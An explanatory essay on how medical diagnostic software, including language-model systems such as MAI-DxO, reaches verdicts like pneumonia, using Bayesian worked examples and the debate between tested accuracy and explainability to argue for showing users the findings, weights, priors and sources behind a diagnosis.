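# Explaining the conclusions of medical diagnostic software so that users can judge them

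## A cough, a stuffy head and a verdict of pneumonia

Medical diagnostic software takes in information about a patient and names a disease that could account for it. One kind, the symptom checker, is a website or phone app for the public. The user answers questions about how they feel and gets back one or more possible conditions, often with advice on whether to see a doctor. Decision support software does a similar job for clinicians, and often runs inside the electronic patient record, where it can use test results already stored there. Image readers analyse X-rays, scans and photographs of the skin or the eye. Recently, patients and doctors have also begun to ask chatbots, which run on language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language.

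Suppose a user enters a cough and a stuffy head into a diagnostic program, and it displays only the word "pneumonia". To most people that looks wrong, because those symptoms sound like a cold. But pneumonia can kill, and doctors do miss it, so the user can't simply dismiss the result. They have to decide whether to get an X-ray, start antibiotics, check what they typed, or close the program and go to bed, and the diagnosis alone gives them no basis for choosing.

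### How a diagnosis follows from findings

Pneumonia is an inflammation of the lung tissue, usually caused by an infection. It isn't visible from outside the body, so a doctor or a program has to infer it from findings. A *finding* is any item of information about the patient used in the inference, such as a cough (a symptom), crackling sounds in the chest (a sign), a blood test result or a shadow on an X-ray.

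Most findings fit more than one disease. Someone with a cough may have a cold, bronchitis (an infection of the airways), influenza, COVID-19 or pneumonia, and asthma and heart failure can also cause coughing. Doctors call the list of diseases that could explain the findings the *differential diagnosis*. To narrow it, they usually need more than the patient's complaint. *Diagnosing acute lower respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours services* covers 1,222 patients seen by 86 doctors in five European countries in early 2022. The odds that a doctor diagnosed pneumonia were about 11 times higher when the chest sounded abnormal through a stethoscope, and about 6 times higher when the patient was in poor general condition. The user with the cough and the stuffy head has given the software neither piece of information. These figures describe what the doctors relied on, which may differ from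 what actually indicates pneumonia.

How much a finding should change anyone's opinion depends on two numbers. The *prior probability* is how likely the disease is in this kind of patient before considering the findings. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. A finding with a ratio of 3 is three times as common in people with the disease. A ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't help in judging whether the patient has the disease, and a ratio below 1 means it makes the disease less likely.

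Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins the two. It is simplest in odds, where odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the finding into account. With several findings, one multiplies the odds by each finding's likelihood ratio in turn, which is accurate only if the findings provide independent information. Fever and sweating, for instance, provide partly the same information, so using both ratios would count some evidence twice.

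Some diagnostic software does this sum. *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* (Baghdadi, Tripathi and colleagues, 2023) describes a web calculator for clinicians that starts from a prior of 2% for outpatients with a cough and 4% for people in an emergency department. Fever has a ratio of 3 and an abnormal chest examination has a ratio of 1.5, so a coughing outpatient with a fever goes from 2% to about 6%. The ratios are rough, because the team sorted risk factors into tiers after an open-ended literature search and a discussion among colleagues, and they call the calculator preliminary. But they published the figures, so a clinician who thinks 3 is too high for fever can dispute that figure.

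### Working the example

The first step is to estimate the prior probability of pneumonia. For *Use of serum C reactive protein and procalcitonin concentrations* (2013), van Vugt, Broekhuizen and colleagues recruited adults who saw a general practitioner with an acute cough in 12 European countries over three winters. The patients then had a chest X-ray, which radiologists judged without knowing anything else about the patient. Of the 2,820 patients with a usable X-ray, 140 (5%) had pneumonia, which is odds of about 1 to 19. The probability may be lower for someone typing into an app at home, since the people in the study had felt ill enough to see a doctor.

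Everyone in the study had a cough, so the 5% already accounts for it, and a program that multiplied by a further ratio for cough would count it twice. Published estimates of how strongly a cough indicates pneumonia are also doubtful. *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting* points out that most studies admitted only patients with a cough, which probably makes cough look like a better clue than it is.

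The studies don't record a stuffy head as such. The closest symptom they record is a runny nose, which counts against pneumonia. Van Vugt and colleagues found six independent predictors of pneumonia: breathlessness, crackles, diminished breath sounds, a fast heartbeat, fever, and the absence of a runny nose. *Prediction model for pneumonia in primary care patients* reports that in a smaller group of 249 Dutch patients, only two clinical features independently predicted pneumonia, feeling ill and, again, the absence of a runny nose.

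How strongly does it count? Take 0.7 as an illustrative ratio. It would hold if half the people with pneumonia had a runny nose, against 72% of everybody else. That is an assumption, though it squares with the one figure to hand: Schierenberg, Minnaard and colleagues (2016), in *External Validation of Prediction Models for Pneumonia in Primary Care Patients*, who pooled the patient records of eight studies, give 71% as the overall share of van Vugt's patients with a runny nose. The sum is then:

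- prior odds: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- posterior odds: 0.053 × 0.7 = 0.037
- posterior probability: 0.037 / 1.037 = 3.6%

When the user entered a second symptom, the probability of pneumonia fell from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 28.

An older study allows a check with real counts. In 1984 Diehr and colleagues published a points score based on 1,819 people who came to an Army emergency department with an acute cough. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness* (Ebell, 2007) lists the points. A runny nose subtracts 2 points and a sore throat subtracts 1. Night sweats, aching muscles and bringing up phlegm all day add 1 each, while breathing faster than 25 times a minute and a temperature of 100 °F (37.8 °C) or more add 2 each. A cough with a runny nose and nothing else therefore scores −2. According to the patient counts in *When should a chest x-ray be used to evaluate acute-onset productive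 cough*, 4 of the 556 people with that score (0.7%) had pneumonia.

Diehr's patients had an overall prior of 2.6%, lower than van Vugt's. But the counts also give a likelihood ratio of about 0.27 for a score of −2, and with the prior of 5% that ratio gives 1.4%. This is much lower than 3.6%, probably partly because of fever. Every patient at −2 in Diehr's study had a runny nose and neither fever nor fast breathing, since either would have raised the score to −1 or higher. The user of the app has said nothing about fever. A program that treats a blank as "no" will give a figure near 1.4%, and one that treats it as "unknown" should give one closer to 3.6%. Both treatments are defensible, and the user would want to know which one the program used.

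Either way the probability is small. Raising it from 3.6% to 50% would take further findings that multiply the odds by 27, and no single sign comes close to that. *Accuracy of Signs and Symptoms for the Diagnosis of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Ebell, Chupp and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of studies that had checked patients by imaging. The SGEM (2020), an emergency medicine podcast, went through the figures with Ebell as its guest. Most symptoms and signs of pneumonia, including a feeling of fever, breathlessness, chest pain and crackles, have a likelihood ratio below 2. The best single sign is egophony, a bleating change in the patient's voice as heard through a stethoscope, with a ratio of 6.17. Its confidence interval runs from 1.34 to 18, so the estimate is very imprecise. If our user had egophony as well, the probability would rise from 3.6% to about 19%.

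Combinations of findings predict pneumonia better than single findings do, but still not very well. With all six of their predictors, van Vugt and colleagues could place only 63 of their 2,820 patients in a high-risk group (an estimated risk above 20%), and 24 of those 63 had pneumonia. When Schierenberg and colleagues tested six such models on patients from other studies, van Vugt's performed best. It scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation of the sick from the rest, although only three data sets, with 699 patients in total, had recorded everything the model needed. Since most patients in even this model's high-risk group didn't have pneumonia, symptoms and signs alone can hardly ever justify an unqualified verdict of "pneumonia", and a cough with a stuffy head suggests that the patient doesn't have it.

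### Four things that could lie behind the verdict

None of this proves that the program is wrong. It may have had more to go on than the user thinks.

Suppose the program runs inside a patient record that includes yesterday's blood test, which showed a level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, above 100 mg/L. In van Vugt and colleagues' study, 35% of patients with a level that high had pneumonia, seven times the share among all patients. The program has picked up a decisive finding that the user overlooked. The right response is to go back to the patient and very likely order an X-ray. Doctors have reason to take this possibility seriously. *Predicting pneumonia in primary care*, by Moore, Stuart and colleagues, cites evidence that primary care physicians miss two thirds of the pneumonias that show on an X-ray. The results reviewed by The SGEM are consistent with this. A doctor's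 overall impression that the patient has pneumonia multiplies the odds by about 6, the highest ratio of any finding, but an impression that the patient doesn't have it only roughly halves them, so it is fairly weak evidence against the program's conclusion.

The verdict may also result from a typing error, such as a temperature of 36.9°C entered as 39.6°C. On Diehr's score, that error adds 2 points, which raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 0.7% to 2.2%. If the breathing rate is also mistyped, as 32 instead of 23, the share rises to 10%. The user needs to see the values the program used, correct any errors and recalculate the score.

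Slips of this kind are common, and they occur in the medical literature too. In the online version of *When should a chest x-ray be used to evaluate acute-onset productive cough*, the table of Diehr's scores lists the percentage of people with pneumonia at a score of 1 point as 808. Any reader can tell that this is impossible and can correct it to 8.8% from the counts beside it (12 people with pneumonia, 124 without). If the misprint had been 88, readers could have detected it only by checking the counts.

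A wrong prior is harder to notice because all the information about the patient may be correct. Ebell describes a 56-year-old man with a cough, a temperature of 38.9 °C, a fast pulse and crackles. If the prior is 5%, as in an ordinary practice, his chance of pneumonia is 27%, and the doctor would order an X-ray before prescribing anything. If the prior is 15%, as in an emergency department, the same findings give a 56% chance. The doctor judges that the higher prior suits this patient, who has come to a clinic for homeless people, and prescribes antibiotics straight away.

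In the eight studies that Schierenberg and colleagues pooled, the share of patients with pneumonia ranged from 5% to 43%, and the 43% came from an emergency department. With 43% as the prior, the probability of pneumonia given a cough and a stuffy head is 35% instead of 3.6%, which might well be enough to put pneumonia at the top of a list. Knowing that a prior "comes from emergency patients" doesn't tell the user much about its size, since only 2.6% of Diehr's emergency patients had pneumonia. The remedy is to replace the prior with one for the setting where the program is used. Until someone does, a prior that is too high will make the program overstate the probability of pneumonia for every patient, so the problem concerns whoever runs the software as well as the user.

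Finally, the program may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold for other patients. Hopstaken and colleagues, who studied 243 Dutch patients in 2003, found diarrhoea among the best predictors of pneumonia. Van Vugt and colleagues could not confirm this with more than ten times as many patients. They suggest that the two groups of patients, or the two definitions of pneumonia, may have differed. Chance in a small sample could also explain it. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, Hopstaken's model scored 0.70 on its original patients but only 0.53 on 3,678 others, in a test by Schierenberg and colleagues. The model had three predictors, few enough for a doctor to notice the diarrhoea and question it. A program with thousands of inputs can pick up many more false patterns, and some models that read chest X-rays have turned out to rely on features of the picture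 unrelated to the lungs. Retyping the temperature or changing the prior won't correct this kind of error, so the user should set the verdict aside, judge the patient by other means and tell the maker.

The screen shows the same word in all four situations, so a doctor can choose the wrong response. A doctor who suspects a typing error when the blood test was actually alarming sends home a patient who needed an X-ray. If the program started from a hospital's prior probability of pneumonia, but the doctor believes it found something in the patient's data, a person with a cold is exposed to unnecessary radiation or antibiotics, and so is the next one.

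### Why waiting for the answer does not help much

Users can't always tell whether a verdict of pneumonia was right by waiting to see what happens, because the disease is hard to diagnose even in hospital, with X-rays and laboratory tests. In 2024 University of Utah Health reported on an analysis of more than 2 million visits to over 100 hospitals for US military veterans. Barbara Jones, a lung and critical care physician, and her colleagues used AI tools to compare the diagnoses patients received on arrival and at discharge. When either diagnosis was pneumonia, the two disagreed more than half the time. Doctors later revised almost 40% of the initial pneumonia diagnoses. A third of the patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia had arrived without one, and those patients did worse than others.

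Doctors expressed uncertainty in their emergency department notes on pneumonia in 58% of cases, and still did in their discharge notes in 48%. So even the final diagnosis is often a best guess. The X-ray doesn't always settle the question. When a second reader reviewed 1,675 of the X-rays in van Vugt and colleagues' study, the two readings matched 94% of the time, but mainly because most of the X-rays plainly showed no pneumonia. Agreement on which patients did have it was only 49%. Baghdadi and colleagues think that in many cases it may never become clear whether the patient had bacterial pneumonia.

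A program trained on the diagnoses those hospitals made when patients arrived would have learned from unreliable labels, because the hospitals later withdrew almost two in five of the pneumonia diagnoses.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the outcome comes late or never becomes clear, the user has to judge the verdict by how the program reached it. An *explanation* here is what the software shows about how it reached its conclusion. It might be a list of the findings with their weights, the prior and its source, a marked-up image, or a paragraph of prose.

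A *faithful* explanation reports what produced the software's output. A *plausible* explanation sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. Ideally an explanation is both, but software can give a plausible explanation that is not faithful, and this failure is easy to miss.

The program that started from the emergency department's 43% prior might display, under "pneumonia", the sentence "Cough is a common symptom of pneumonia." Any doctor would agree, but the cough did not change the program's estimate, because the prior already accounted for it. The sentence would still give a general practitioner a little more confidence in a number that is almost ten times too high. A faithful explanation would read something like "Starting point: 43%, from emergency patients. Stuffy nose: lowers this to 35%." This is clumsier and less reassuring, but she would see within seconds that the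 starting point is wrong for her patients.

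## Why the user needs more than the verdict and an accuracy figure

The maker of the program could give the general practitioner an accuracy figure instead of a breakdown of the sum. Under "pneumonia", the screen would read "correct in 90% of cases". The figure is useful if it comes from a good test, and some philosophers and doctors think it is all she needs.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

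Accuracy is an average over the patients in a test. Suppose 1,000 people with a cough see a general practitioner and 50 of them have pneumonia, the same 5% as in van Vugt and colleagues' study. The program detects 45 of the 50 and correctly displays "no pneumonia" for 855 of the other 950. It is right about 900 people, so the maker can advertise 90% accuracy. But it displays "pneumonia" for 95 people who don't have it, so only 45 of the 140 people who get that verdict (32%) have the disease. A program that displayed "no pneumonia" for everybody would be 95% accurate but detect no cases.

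An accuracy figure is an average over all patients, so the maker of a program that diagnoses pneumonia can make it more informative by also displaying a probability for each patient. If the program is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the disease turns out to be present, then half of the patients given a probability of 50% have pneumonia. That probability is still an average, though over a smaller group. The group may include patients who had a temperature of 39.6 °C and a patient whose temperature someone mistyped as 39.6 °C, and they all get the same probability.

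Some programs withhold their verdict when the result is too uncertain, which does tell the user something about the case at hand. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of one such program in online urgent care, mainly for respiratory and urinary complaints. The program gave no recommendation in 21% of cases. The study didn't discuss what made the program more or less confident, which the article's writer would have liked to know.

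The user often has information that the program lacks. The patient knows that he was shivering last night, or that he gets this cough every spring. The doctor has watched him walk in and can listen to his chest.

Software can get some of the information it lacks by asking for it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the same model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel version asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795. However, a program gets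 answers only to the questions it asks, and it can't hear crackles in a patient's lungs through a chat window.

### Counting the crackles twice

To combine what she knows with the program's result, the doctor has to know what the result already includes. Suppose the program displays a 50% probability of pneumonia, and the doctor then listens to the patient's chest and hears crackles. Take 3 as the likelihood ratio for crackles. (That is generous, since the figures from Ebell and colleagues put it below 2, but it keeps the sums easy.)

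A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. If the program's figure doesn't account for the crackles, the doctor should multiply the odds by 3, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. If a nurse entered the crackles earlier, the figure already accounts for them and should stay at 50%.

She can't tell from "50%" whether she should multiply. If she multiplies when she shouldn't, she believes 75% where the evidence supports 50%, and if she doesn't multiply when she should, she believes 50% where it supports 75%. A difference that large can determine whether a doctor orders an X-ray first or prescribes antibiotics straight away, as with the man in Ebell's example.

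A program may also have given the crackles less weight than the doctor would. Baghdadi and colleagues' calculator has a ratio of 1.5 for an abnormal chest examination. A doctor who has ticked that box, and who thinks crackles deserve a 3, should multiply the odds only by the missing factor of 2, which turns a displayed 50% into 67%. Or the program may have treated a blank field as "no crackles" and lowered the odds. If its ratio for absent crackles was 0.8, she has to divide by 0.8 before multiplying by 3, which turns 50% into 79%. So, depending on how the program handled the crackles, a displayed 50% can justify a final estimate of 50%, 67%, 75% or 79%.

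A user who hears crackles in a patient's lungs can often enter them and let the program take them into account, provided that it has a field for them and she can see whether somebody has already filled it in. If there is no field for what she noticed, she has to combine it with the program's conclusion herself. A chatbot accepts anything she types, but she may not be able to tell how much difference it made to the answer.

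The doctor needs only the list of findings that went into the verdict and, ideally, how much each one counted. She doesn't need to understand how the program works internally.

### Who answers for the decision

A doctor has to answer for how she uses the program even if she can't improve on its accuracy. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability still assume human supervision. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) adds that nobody has settled how the practice, the doctor and the vendor would share the blame if a lightly supervised program got a diagnosis wrong. If a patient with a cold reacts badly to antibiotics and asks why he got them, it is a poor answer to tell him that the program is right 90% of the time.

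A doctor who consults a colleague can ask why. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, takes this as the model for software and concludes that an algorithm too complex for its developer to understand is probably a bad candidate for health care. That conclusion goes well beyond what the crackles example can support.

### The case for relying on tested accuracy

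Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued against demands that medical software explain its conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. London thinks this is normal in medicine and often reasonable, because evidence that a treatment helps can be much firmer than any theory of how it helps.

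Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on theories of mechanism. In the 1980s they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. London concludes that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is a mistake where doctors know little about causes, and that regulators should instead insist on careful testing for a specific use. If an opaque program diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly and a readable one diagnoses 80, choosing the readable one means ten more wrong diagnoses for every 100 patients.

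Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a result if a reliable process produced it, and that people can judge reliability from outside. They can check how the developers verified and validated the program, whether its results hold up when conditions change, how it has performed in earlier use, and what expertise went into it. Durán and Jongsma also argue that the demand for transparency leads to a regress, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the user needs a reason to trust the second. That is a fair worry about opaque models, whose critics say such explanations can mislead. But Durán and Jongsma don't conclude that doctors should simply obey a reliable program, because a doctor can be justified in believing a result and still have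 to decide what to do for the patient.

Doctors can use diagnostic software without knowing how it works, as patients do with drugs, but they need to know what information it used. A patient can safely take paracetamol even though scientists still argue about how it relieves pain, but before he takes two tablets he needs to know whether his cold remedy already contains it. Similarly, a doctor who hears crackles in a patient's lungs needs to know whether the software has already taken them into account before she counts them as further evidence for its diagnosis.

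A program can also be reliable for some patients but not for others. This turned out to be true of Hopstaken's model, which has diarrhoea among its predictors.

### Software that outdiagnoses doctors

When London wrote, image readers were the main success. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's peer-reviewed study of MAI-DxO, which provides much stronger evidence for his position. According to the study's summary, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system was 83.2% accurate on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% accurate on 325 emergency department cases. Generalist doctors scored 36.1% and 46.8%. A doctor with that record needs a very good reason to overrule the system.

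Nobody in the study examined a patient, though. Nori and colleagues describe the set-up in their 2025 preprint, which covered only the journal cases. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the program then asks questions and requests tests from a "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. Another language model marks the doctor's or program's diagnosis. Doctors who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies objected to only eight, and decided that none gave the diagnosis away. Still, real test results are sometimes misleading, and results invented to fit the case presumably mislead less often.

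Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* says the emergency cases are also written simulations. They come from the records of patients the hospital later admitted, so they leave out people the emergency department sent home with a cold. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis on file in 13.

The size of the lead depends on whether the doctors could use references. In the 2025 study, 21 generalists worked without search engines or other references, because the cases are online, and scored 19.9%. In the *Science* study, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them. The "4 times" in the headline fits only the doctors without references. Compared with those who had references, the ratio is 2.3, and in the emergency cases it is 1.7. Outside a study, generalists would also refer many such patients to specialists. The panel seems to add little accuracy. Infobae's *Microsoft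 afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the difficult cases right, and that the panel mostly saved money on tests.

This doesn't yet mean much for someone with a cough and a stuffy head. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives, because none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless illness. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often the system would diagnose pneumonia in a person with a cold.

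The doctors got all their information in writing, from the same gatekeeper as the software, and couldn't see the patient or listen to their chest. The study is therefore a fair comparison of reasoning from a file, and the software did clearly better. It can't show whether a doctor in the room with the patient would have something to add.

A 2026 Harvard study by Brodeur and colleagues, also in *Science*, comes closer to practice because it includes the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Using the information available on arrival, OpenAI's o1 model named the right diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50–55% for doctors, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. With more detail, the model scored 82% and doctors 70–79%. The model again read only text. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) that the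 model's performance holds up on real clinical data, but this doesn't mean patients would do better if hospitals simply deployed it.

Another result from the study, 89% against 34% for treatment plans, looks less reliable. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, says that the scoring adds up points over 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a long list scores higher than a short, well-chosen one.

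### Whether the doctor makes things worse

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Drawing on a review of articles published since January 2024, they argue that language models already match or beat doctors at five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and the choice of tests. They expect the gap to widen, because the models are improving while doctors who rely on them lose skills. They also argue that once software alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is better than the two together, so a doctor who checks the output will tend to make it worse.

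Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two reviews of how well people and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance where the AI had been better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI beat neither the AI alone nor the best clinicians. Emanuel and his co-authors partly blame people's tendency to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate.

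Suppose the software is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the doctor overrules it in 20. If she picks the 20 at random, about 16 of the verdicts she rejects were right and 4 were wrong. She loses 16 correct diagnoses and gains at most 4, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68% or less.

To do better than the software, a doctor has to overrule it mainly where it is wrong, and an accuracy figure can't help her find those cases. So Emanuel and his co-authors have a point. A doctor who sees only a verdict, has a worse record than the program and has no extra information should accept the verdict. A list of inputs could at least point her to the mistyped temperature or the emergency department's prior. Whether doctors use explanations that well has to be tested, and some experiments have found that a convincing explanation can increase over-reliance.

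Critics quickly found weak spots in the essay. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. Two of the co-authors also have a stake in the outcome, because Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that doctors have to stay in the loop. In an interview for Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he said that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That is more an appeal than an argument. He made better points to *WIRED*, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 relayed in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He said that some of the studies cited are simulations instead of blinded trials, and that some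 contradict the conclusion. He also cited a February 2026 article reporting that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot.

The evidence on early diagnosis is mixed too. Differential diagnosis is one of the five tasks on the essay's list. But Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that the 21 language models in a Mass General Brigham study were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at reasoning towards one from a vague complaint. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the model had its clearest lead when patients first arrived and information was scarcest. The studies used different tasks, so both findings may be right.

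In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a doctor, objects to judging software by its performance on a task, because better performance doesn't guarantee healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language model improved the way clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to wait for trials with real patients. It doesn't support keeping the doctor in charge, though, because the Kenyan clinicians were in charge and their patients did no better with the software's help.

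### What a patient needs in order to object

So far, the reason for giving the doctor more information has been that she might improve the diagnosis. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm start from the patient instead. They argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis made with AI, and that explainability should mean giving them what they need to do so effectively.

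To judge a diagnosis, patients need to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between it and the health professionals. A patient with a stuffy head, for example, might learn that the program used a temperature of 39.6 °C, that its developers tested it mostly on hospital patients, how often its pneumonia verdicts are wrong, and whether a doctor looked at the case or only passed on the result. He could then dispute the temperature immediately, or ask for a second opinion if no doctor was involved.

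Ploug and Holm say that this demand is weaker than many calls for explainable AI, and that meeting it needn't make a program less accurate. If they are right, London's trade-off doesn't arise, because an opaque program can come with all four kinds of information. The patient's claim rests on his being the one who takes the antibiotics, so it holds even if he is wrong most times he objects.

### When a tested verdict is enough

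London's position fits best where the user has nothing to add. One example is a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A camera supplies the data, and the person operating it usually can't see anything in the retina that the program would miss. If a positive result simply sends the patient to an eye specialist, and tests on similar patients have shown that the program is accurate, the operator can act on the result without knowing how the program reached it. A less accurate program would be a worse choice there, even if its reasoning were easier to follow.

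At the other extreme, the person with the cough types in the data himself, a doctor may add an examination, and the right prior probability could be 5% or 43% depending on where he is. If the program gives only a verdict, the user can't use what he knows to judge it, however well the program did in tests. If an opaque program is clearly the most accurate for patients like him, the clinic should still use it, but should display the findings and the prior.

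Systems that ask good questions may shift this balance, because the more information they collect from the patient, the less the doctor can add. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors, who, unlike the doctors in the simulations, may see a patient in person.

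## What a user must be shown to judge a diagnosis

Suppose a general practitioner enters a patient's cough and stuffy head, and the program puts pneumonia first because it started from an emergency department's prior of 43%. A screen that let her judge the verdict would display something like this:

- Findings used: cough, stuffy nose. Not entered: temperature, breathing rate, chest examination, blood tests.
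- Weights: cough, none (everyone in the starting group had one); stuffy nose, multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.7.
- Ranking: pneumonia, then a cold. A cold fits the stuffy nose better but is less common among emergency patients.
- Probability of pneumonia: 35%.
- Source of the weights: a published study, with a link.
- Tested on: emergency patients, 43% of whom had pneumonia.
- Most useful next step: measure C-reactive protein.

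Regulators have drawn up lists of their own, but this one follows from the ways in which a verdict can go wrong.

### The findings and their weights

The list of findings lets the doctor catch a mistyped temperature. The time of each measurement helps too, because a normal temperature means less if the patient took paracetamol an hour earlier.

The user also needs to see what information the program lacked. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians wanted to know when a model had left out part of a patient's history, and they could accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short.

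Listing only some of the findings behind a diagnosis can mislead users. For *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) asked seven healthcare practitioners to judge a program's diagnoses of fictional patients with balance problems. The program was a mock-up whose diagnoses and explanations the researchers had written in advance. Four participants saw all the patient's details listed under the diagnosis, while three saw only the examination results. Participants who saw only the examination results assumed that the program had ignored the symptoms and medical history, and one said that this lowered their confidence in it. Software that displays only the most important findings should therefore indicate that it also used others.

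Even a complete list of findings doesn't explain much without their weights. One participant who had seen the full list complained that "it just tells me what I know already." Three participants asked how much each finding had contributed, and some wanted to see the evidence against the diagnosis. In the running case, "Pneumonia, based on cough and stuffy head" seems to give two reasons for pneumonia. If the software shows the direction and size of each weight, the doctor can see that neither finding accounts for the diagnosis and look for whatever does.

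### Why pneumonia and not a cold

A finding can fit pneumonia and still fit something else better. Suppose that half of the people with pneumonia have a stuffy nose and 90% of those with a cold do. Suppose also that the program started from 43% for pneumonia and 15% for a cold. (Apart from the 43%, these figures are only illustrations.) To compare the two diseases, one multiplies each starting figure by how often the disease causes a stuffy nose:

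- pneumonia: 43 × 0.5 = 21.5
- cold: 15 × 0.9 = 13.5

The program ranks pneumonia above a cold only because of the starting probabilities it used, since the stuffy nose favours a cold. If it had started from 5% for pneumonia and 40% for a cold, which are closer to the figures in a general practice, the results would be 2.5 and 36, and the cold would rank far higher. To work this out, a doctor needs to see both diseases with their starting probabilities, not just the reasons for pneumonia.

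The diagnosis at the top of a list can also be less likely than it looks. The program gives pneumonia a probability of about 35% and a cold about 22%, with the rest divided among bronchitis, influenza and other possibilities. Pneumonia ranks first, but the odds are almost two to one that the patient has something else.

Some lists put dangerous diseases first so that nobody forgets to rule them out. This is sensible, but the screen has to show that the list is ordered this way, because "check for pneumonia" and "this is probably pneumonia" call for different decisions.

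Participants in Bussone and colleagues' study wanted a differential diagnosis for a quarter of the suggestions they saw, often when they were unsure themselves. One participant pointed out that many findings match many diseases.

### What a probability of 80% should mean

The mock-up gave a confidence figure with each diagnosis, such as 19% for Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear. Comments from four of the seven participants showed that they didn't understand the percentage. One asked whether it was the chance that the diagnosis was correct, and another wanted to know where the number came from.

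If a program is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients to whom it gives an 80% probability of pneumonia should turn out to have it. Chance could easily put the count anywhere from 72 to 88. If only 60 have it, the program is overconfident, and the doctor should read its "80%" as something closer to 60%. To test calibration, the maker has to do this count for each range of probabilities, using patients with independently established diagnoses.

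The confidence figures in the mock-up had no such meaning. The researchers randomly assigned half of the diagnoses a confidence below 30% and the other half a confidence above 75%, and two of the four diagnoses in each half were correct. Participants accepted 21 of the 26 high-confidence suggestions and 18 of the 26 low-confidence ones, so they paid little attention to the figure. They were right to give it little weight, but they couldn't have known that, because the screen didn't show whether earlier diagnoses with similar figures had been correct.

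Besides being well calibrated, a program's probabilities have to differ between people who have the disease and people who don't. A program that gave every adult with a cough a 5% probability of pneumonia would have been perfectly calibrated for van Vugt and colleagues' patients, but it would have been no use to any of them.

### The source of the weights and the patients in the tests

A link to the medical source lets the doctor judge whether to trust the weight the program gives a symptom. If the program counts diarrhoea as evidence of pneumonia, she can follow the link to Hopstaken's study of 243 patients and find that a much larger study didn't confirm the association.

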